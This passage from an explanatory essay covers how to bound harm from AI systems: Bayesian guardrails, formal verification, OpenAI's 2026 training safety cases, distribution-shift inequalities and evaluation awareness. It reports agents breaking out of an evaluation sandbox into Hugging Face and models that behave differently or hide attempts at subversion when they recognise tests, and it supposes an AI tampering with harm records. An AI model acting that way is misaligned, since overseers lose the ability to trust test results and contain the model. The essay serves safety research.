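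Sometimes it helps to specify the whole system instead of its parts. For example, a collision is easy to define, but nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and, if they don't, trigger a backup action such as pulling over.

### Keeping several theories

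*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses many world models, called theories. Each theory gives probabilities for what the AI will observe and for whether an action will cause harm. The method starts with a prior over the theories and updates it by Bayes' theorem as observations arrive. A separate program, called a guardrail, blocks a proposed action if a plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

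They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' opinions could drown out that member's warning. The safest policy is to follow the theory that predicts the most harm, but someone can always invent a theory in which an action is disastrous. The guardrail therefore ignores theories that the data make very improbable.

The rule uses a cut-off α between 0 and 1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any of the theories kept.

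| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Kept if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25/0.95 = 0.26 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 |

With α at 0.5, the guardrail uses only theory A, and the bound is 0.001. At 0.1 it also uses B, and the bound is 0.02. At 0.05 or below it uses all three, and the bound is 0.6. The probability-weighted average over the theories is 0.0007 + 0.005 + 0.03, or about 0.036.

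If the developer tolerates a 3% chance of harm, the guardrail would allow the action with α at 0.1 but block it with α at 0.05, even though the evidence is the same. A guardrail based on the average would also block it. If the tolerance were 5%, the average would be low enough to allow the action, even though the chance of harm is 60% if theory C is true.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let P* be the prior probability of the true theory, and δ the risk the developer accepts that the bound is wrong. Under the theorem, if the cut-off α is less than δP*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound for any action the AI considers.

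If the three theories started out equally probable, P* is 1/3. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The guardrail then keeps theory C, and the bound is 0.6. A developer who had fixed α at 0.06 beforehand would get a bound of 0.02, but the theorem would guarantee it with only 82% probability. Even that guarantee would not hold if the developer chose α after seeing the posterior.

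The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability, which starts at 3 in this example. Because the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a share ever reaches 20 times its purchase price is at most one in 20, since otherwise buying it and selling at that price would be profitable on average. The reciprocal therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 60. With at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior stays above 1/60, or about 0.017, which is enough to pass the cut-off.

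The observations need not be independent or come from a fixed distribution, so the theorem also covers an AI whose actions change what it later observes, provided the true theory describes those changes correctly.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no cut-off, for independent observations from a fixed distribution. They multiply each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, and use the harm probability of the theory with the largest product as the bound. In the example, the products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.03, so the bound is theory C's harm probability, again 0.6. The bound is certain to hold eventually, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

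### If the true theory is missing

Both results require the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior above zero. Suppose an AI recommends doses of a drug, and under each theory the risk is the same for every dose. The drug actually builds up in the body and causes harm only at the tenth dose. After nine harmless doses, the posterior favours the theories that assign the lowest risk, and the guardrail approves the tenth. The theories are misspecified, and more data of the same kind would have lowered the estimated risk further.

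Adding theories makes the set more likely to include the true one, but also makes the guardrail more cautious. With a million equally probable theories, 95% confidence requires a cut-off below 0.00000005. Almost any theory that the data have not ruled out could then block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. When the priors are unequal, the developer must also assume a minimum for P*, because nobody knows which theory is true.

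Records of harm can be misleading as well. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the data cannot favour either. If the AI tampers with the records, the new data will favour the wrong theory. A low enough cut-off keeps both theories, and if the correct one counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

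Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated game. An agent could choose up to 25 times among ten slot machines, whose average payouts depended on a hidden ten-digit code of zeros and ones. A machine exploded and ended the game if it paid out more than a set amount, so the most rewarding choices were also the most dangerous. All 1,024 possible codes started with equal probability, so the true theory was always among those considered.

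With a very low cut-off α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With a cut-off near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate cut-offs performed much like averaging over theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. At 95% confidence, the theorem's guarantee would apply only to very cautious settings, with α below about 0.00005.

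At high cut-offs, the guardrail usually overestimated the risk when all actions were counted together, but usually underestimated it for actions with a true risk of 50%. So a guardrail can have a high overall success rate and still fail on the actions that matter most.

The limit for each action also has to depend on how many actions the AI will take. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many deaths when it permitted actions with up to a 10% risk. Twenty-five actions with a 10% risk each would be fatal 93% of the time. To keep the total risk of 25 actions below 1%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.04%.

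No computer can calculate the exact posterior over all plausible theories of the real world. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to approximate it and to find the cautious theories. The resulting bound on harm would be an estimate unless someone could bound the networks' errors. The AI that proposes actions might also learn to exploit those errors.

### The dispute over proofs about the world

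Critics of formal verification for AI object that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. For example, engineers used a formal tool to check the design of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The check covered design errors, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

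They also doubt that anyone can model the most serious threats. To predict whether an arbitrary DNA sequence could harm people, a model might have to simulate a virus in a human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even a perfect model would need data about the initial state of what it simulates, and a map of just one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 petabytes.

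Defenders reply that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. They add that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter, and that engineers have reliable simplified models of fluids, materials and circuits. Researchers are translating some of this knowledge into formal languages that a computer can check, and defenders expect AI to do much of the proof writing.

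Better proof-writing would help the verifier more than the world model. Critics argue that an AI able to build world models might itself be dangerous, in which case its help would come too late. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to avoid this by training proof-writing AI only on mathematics and computer science, but such a system would know little about viruses or people.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, whether or not anyone writes them down. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, accurate models must be possible. This last argument seems weaker, because a dangerous plan requires understanding only the parts of the world it relies on, while a safety proof must cover every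 way the AI could cause harm.

Another objection is that a proof about a machine doesn't show that the buyer's machine is the one the proof describes. A chatbot's user has even less evidence, since the company could be running a different model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe proposals for hardware that reveals tampering, which would solve part of this problem, but critics expect that outsiders would still need continuous physical inspections.

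The two sides disagree less about narrow devices. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips with a provable off switch. To guarantee that a synthesiser refuses every sequence on a fixed list, engineers must verify its software and hardware. They would need a model of the human body only if they wanted to prove that nothing it makes can hurt anyone. Even some enthusiasts for formal methods consider proofs of that kind wildly unrealistic, though they do expect to prove, for instance, that a controller never runs two motors in opposite directions at once.

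### Safety cases in 2026

Both approaches have institutional support. Dalrymple wrote his paper at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the paper lists his Safeguarded AI agenda as one of the guaranteed-safe approaches. Bengio and three of his co-authors are affiliated with LawZero, a non-profit he founded. But no one appears to have published a bound of either kind on the harm from a deployed general-purpose chatbot.

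AI companies have turned to a looser method, the safety case, from older safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument can draw on tests, monitoring and expert judgement as well as proofs or bounds. In 2024 Anthropic thought that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety was probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

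OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a research model gained limited internet access in September. On 28 September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for the training process itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

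The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, test sandboxes by having models try to escape, and store agents' records where no one can alter them. An urgent alert should reach a person on call, and the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges it within a set time. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment.

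They also divide responsibility. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an employee who did not help write the case looks for flaws in its argument and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

These are mostly safeguards and procedures, and deriving a bound on harm from them would require further assumptions. For example, a safety case that multiplied the failure rates of the sandbox, the monitor and the automatic pause would need evidence that the three safeguards fail independently.

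In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the full list would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, that it relies on enumerating risks. A list of risks, like a list of theories, may leave out the dangerous one. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it.

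OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October with additional safeguards and no internet access for training, Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

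Outsiders will check some of the evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether demanding tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

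How much we can infer from the absence of recorded attempts depends on how reliably attempts are detected. If a model could hide every attempt, a clean record would put no upper bound on how often it tried.

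## What carries a bound from tested to untested inputs

Test results alone put no limit on what a system does with an input outside the tests. Suppose a system returns 0, 1 and 2 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. The function f(x) = x fits these results, but so does

f(x) = x + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At x = 3 this function equals 3 + 6c, which can be any number at all. Testing x = 3 as well would fix c, but one could then add a term that is zero at all four inputs and leaves x = 4 open. The same construction works for any finite number of tests.

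Trained networks that agree on tested inputs can also differ on untested ones. Mouli and colleagues trained networks on the equation with a sharp moving front, using inputs between 0.6 and 0.7, and the predictions were accurate in that range. For inputs between 0.5 and 0.55, the predictions contained a large false oscillation whose position depended on the random seed used in training.

A bound on untested inputs therefore needs a link between them and the tested ones. If engineers know that the slope of f stays between −2 and 2, then f(3) must lie between 0 and 4. If they know instead that f(−x) = −f(x), the three tests also determine the values at −1 and −2, but not at 3. This knowledge has to come from outside the tests, because three results cannot rule out a much steeper slope between the tested inputs.

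The table gives the link behind each kind of bound or estimate discussed so far.

| Section | Link between tested and untested inputs |
|---|---|
| Certifying a physical system from few tests | Independent inputs within fixed ranges, and an unchanged mean |
| Worst-case error bounds for machine-learned models of atoms | New arrangements of atoms similar to the training data |
| Prediction intervals for learned physics emulators | Exchangeability, or a known equation |
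| Predictions from the statistical physics of neural networks | Resemblance to a simpler network, such as an infinitely wide one |
| Output bounds computed from a network's weights | The weights, and an exact description of the input set |
| Generalization bounds for large language models | New examples from the training distribution |
| The probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt | The same prompt and the same sampling procedure |
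| Rare failures across many prompts | The same distribution of prompts, and sometimes an assumed tail |
| Bounding harm with a model of the world | A correct world model, or a set of theories that includes the true one |

### Three inequalities for a limited shift

Many of these links require the inputs in use to come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Engineers can relax this requirement to allow a limited change in the distribution. Let p be the failure rate under the test distribution and q the rate in use, and suppose that the system, its surroundings and the judge stay the same.

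If no input is more than M times as likely in use as in testing, then the same is true of all the failing inputs together. So q ≤ Mp, where p is the failure rate in testing and q is the failure rate in use. With M = 10, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 100,000. But if some inputs that appear in use had no chance of appearing in the tests, no finite M satisfies the condition.

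The total variation distance, V, is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs between the test distribution and the new one. The failing inputs are one such set, so q ≤ p + V, where p is the failure rate under the test distribution and q is the rate under the new one. This inequality holds even when some inputs are entirely new, but it is useless for rare failures unless V is tiny. If V is 1%, a failure rate of one in a million could rise to about 1%.

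The third inequality uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D of the new distribution from the old, or the average logarithm of how much likelier each input in use has become. Recording only whether each input fails discards information and so cannot increase the divergence. Therefore

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D.

If p is one in a million and D is one nat, the failure rate q can rise to about 9.5%. At that rate, the first term is 0.095 × ln(95,000), or about 1.09, and the second is about −0.09, so they add up to about 1. Even a shift of 0.01 nats allows a failure rate of about 0.16%, which is about 1,600 times the original rate.

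One nat is a modest shift for text. Divergence adds up across tokens, so an average of 0.01 nats per token, meaning a typical token is about 1% more likely than before, adds up to one nat over a 100-token prompt.

More testing lowers the limit on q only slowly. If a developer runs 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three limits p to one in 1,000, and a shift of one nat then allows a q of about 22%. Three million tests without a failure, a thousand times as many, would limit p to one in a million, but q could still be 9.5%, a little less than half the earlier limit.

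None of these inequalities can be tightened without more information. In the worst case for one nat, every failing input becomes about 95,000 times more likely and every other input about 9.5% less likely. M is then about 95,000 and V about 9.5%, so all three inequalities give the same limit, which the failure rate reaches.

Ordinary shifts rarely single out the failing inputs like this. Changes in users' prompts had only a modest effect on failure rates between OpenAI's releases. Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. These records help estimate the next shift, but they don't bound it.

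An attacker singles out the failing inputs. Suppose an attacker finds one prompt on which the system always fails and sends only that prompt. If the prompt had probability r under the test distribution, then M is 1/r, V is 1 − r and D is ln(1/r). For a twenty-word prompt drawn at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, M is 10⁸⁰, V is almost exactly 1 and D is 184 nats. All three inequalities still hold, but they allow a failure rate of 100%, which is the rate the attacker gets.

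If attackers send 0.1% of all prompts, V is at most 0.1%, so they can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. On a service that receives a million prompts a day, that is up to 1,000 extra failures. A limit on what an attacker can achieve has to hold for every input the attacker might choose. Bounds computed from a network's weights do hold for every input within their input sets.

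### A new domain without labels

Developers often have plenty of inputs from the new setting but no correct answers for them. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) asked what these unlabelled inputs reveal about a classifier's error. One example is a spam filter trained on some users' email and then used for a new user.

The first bound used total variation distance, which had two problems. Nobody can accurately estimate that distance, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. Total variation also counts changes in every possible set of inputs, including sets irrelevant to the filter's mistakes.

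They therefore count only sets on which two filters of the chosen type disagree. Let d be twice the largest change in the probability of such a set. For any filter h of that type,

error on new mail ≤ error on old mail + d/2 + λ,

where λ is the lowest combined error, on old mail plus new mail, that any single filter of that type can achieve.

The proof compares h with the filter h* that achieves this minimum. On new mail, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree changes by at most d/2 between old and new mail. On old mail, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Together, these limits show that the error of h on new mail is at most its error on old mail plus d/2 plus λ, where λ is the sum of the errors of h* on both kinds of mail.

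Unlabelled mail is enough to estimate d. The developer trains a detector, chosen from the same family of disagreement sets, to tell old mail from new. If the best detector is right 55% of the time on an equal mix, d/2 is 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 0.10. If the error on old mail is 2% and λ is 1%, the error on new mail is at most 13%, plus an allowance for sampling. But finding the best detector is usually computationally intractable, and a worse one would give too small a d and too low a bound.

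The allowance for sampling can be large. It depends on the VC dimension of the filters, a measure of how many different patterns they can fit. Even with a VC dimension of 10, Ben-David and colleagues' formula requires about two million unlabelled emails from each domain to reduce the allowance to 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With a VC dimension of a million and a million emails, the allowance is about 21, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

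More unlabelled mail does not help estimate λ, because λ depends on the correct labels for the new mail. Suppose 30% of everyone's mail consists of newsletters, which the old users consider spam and the new user wants to read. The old and new mail look identical, so d is zero. The filter makes no mistakes for the old users but is wrong about 30% of the new user's mail. λ is also 30%, since any filter must misclassify each newsletter for either the old users or the new user. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring λ usually requires at least some labelled data from the new domain. In physics, Haußmann and colleagues describe the corresponding change in the relation between inputs and outputs as "typically unobservable".

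Choosing a different formula does not avoid the problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that unlabelled inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each label is for each new input.

Suppose a clinic's classifier diagnoses a disease in everyone who coughs and no one else. Half the patients have the disease. Of those who have it, 90% cough, compared with 30% of the others, so the classifier is right 80% of the time. Then the share of patients who cough rises from 60% to 84%. If the chance of having the disease is the same as before, both for patients who cough and for those who don't, the accuracy is now 77%. If the disease has spread but patients with and without it are as likely to cough as before, 90% of patients now have it, and the accuracy is 88%. The share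 of patients who cough is consistent with both explanations. With neither assumption, the accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Conformal prediction has the same limit. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that no method can guarantee prediction sets that both have the stated coverage for every class and are small enough to be useful, unless it has labels from the new setting or makes a further assumption.

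*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a new benchmark for the achievable error, which gives better error rates without limiting the size of the shift. But the guarantee is still relative to that benchmark.

### How the methods do in practice

A more recent method for neural networks searches for the worst plausible labels for the new inputs. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second network, the critic, to agree with the original on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The critic's discrepancy is its rate of disagreement on new inputs minus its rate on old ones.

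The discrepancy of the true labels is the original network's error on new inputs minus its error on old ones, which is the increase the developer wants to bound. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, adding it to the error on old inputs gives an upper bound on the error on new ones. For example, if the original network has an error of 5% on old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 22% of new ones, the bound is 5% + (22% − 2%) = 25%, apart from an allowance for sampling.

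Nobody can check this condition without the new labels. It can fail because the critics are too simple to represent the truth, or because training does not find the best critic. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved that with more than two classes, the usual loss functions can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic. When this happens, the bound is tighter than it should be and may be false.

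Marchant and colleagues proposed a corrected formula and compared it with Rosenfeld and Garg's on 130 combinations of image classifiers and shifts. The corrected formula gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. But when the developer allowed only a small chance of a false bound, both formulas gave false bounds more often than allowed. Marchant and colleagues also let an attacker alter up to half of the new images to widen the gap between the bound and the true error. The corrected formula again gave larger discrepancies than the alternatives, but they warn that the condition behind the bound may not hold in such cases.

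Other methods predict accuracy on new inputs without claiming to bound it. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. One of the better methods, average thresholded confidence, picks a confidence level so that the share of familiar inputs above it matches the model's accuracy on those inputs. The method then uses the share of new inputs above the same level as its predicted accuracy. Another bases its prediction on how often different models agree.

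The table shows how well these two methods ranked models by their true accuracy on new data. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 no relation, and −1 a completely reversed ranking. The last column shows how many of the ten methods scored above 0.7.

| New data | Confidence method | Agreement method | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with digital corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
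| Objects against new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Researchers had most often tested such methods on digital corruptions, so earlier results were too favourable. Rankings were especially poor for groups that break a pattern in the training data. In one collection of portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, and models learn to label blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence will then overestimate the models' accuracy on blond men. Even with a perfect ranking, a developer would know only which model to prefer, and that model might still fail too often to use.

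Classifiers that screen prompts for language models show a similar drop. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) describes one that reads the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and scores each prompt for maliciousness. When test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, a malicious prompt scored higher than a harmless one in 99.7% of random pairs. When the researchers held out whole datasets from training, this fell to 91.2%. The share of pairs in the wrong order was about 29 times as high, although every dataset was meant to represent the same task.

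### Models that can recognise a test

Unlike a steel plate, a language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently during the test. If it does, the test cases and the real cases are not exchangeable, and good test results may not carry over to real use.

In September 2025, the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they believe they are being tested. Williams and colleagues later ran the same family of tests on GPT-5.2. Between 1.2% and 26.8% of its reasoning transcripts from alignment tests, depending on the group of tests, included a statement that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of those from real use. Between 62% and 76% of the alignment-test transcripts included reasoning about how its overseers would judge it, compared with 0.12% of those from real use.

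When asked to identify tests, GPT-5.2 also flagged at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The total variation distance V between tests and real use is at least the difference between the two flagging rates, about 93 percentage points, so the inequality q ≤ p + V cannot give a limit below about 93% for these tests, however rarely the model fails them.

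A detector's failure to tell OpenAI's simulated conversations from real ones does not prove that the distance between the two is small, since a better detector might find a difference. The same caution applies to coding tasks, where Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate the responses of software tools. When they gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code and other context, a second model mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that context, it did so 11.6% of the time.

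Signs of this recognition also appear in models' internal activations. In all six models that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines, a simple weighted sum of these activations separates test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this internal signal grows as a power law of model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. If the trend continues, tests that work on today's models may be less informative about larger ones.

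A model that recognises a test does not always change its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that how well open models detect a test, how much this affects their behaviour and how well researchers can control that effect can differ greatly. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show that the test results are wrong, but it does mean that developers need separate evidence that the model behaves the same way when it mistakes the test for real use.

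Some developers now check whether their models recognise tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in real traffic. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In those tests, Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak, which its developers think may help it resist. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning during tests of its abilities, yet when asked, it identified almost all of those transcripts as tests.

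Test conditions can also differ from those the evaluators assume. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills that was supposed to isolate them from outside systems. Comparing the test prompts with real ones would not have revealed the problem, because it was in the test environment.

A failure rate measured in a sealed environment applies only while the environment stays sealed, just as the delivery drone's guarantee applied only while the wind model was right. Running more prompts there would not make the seal more reliable.
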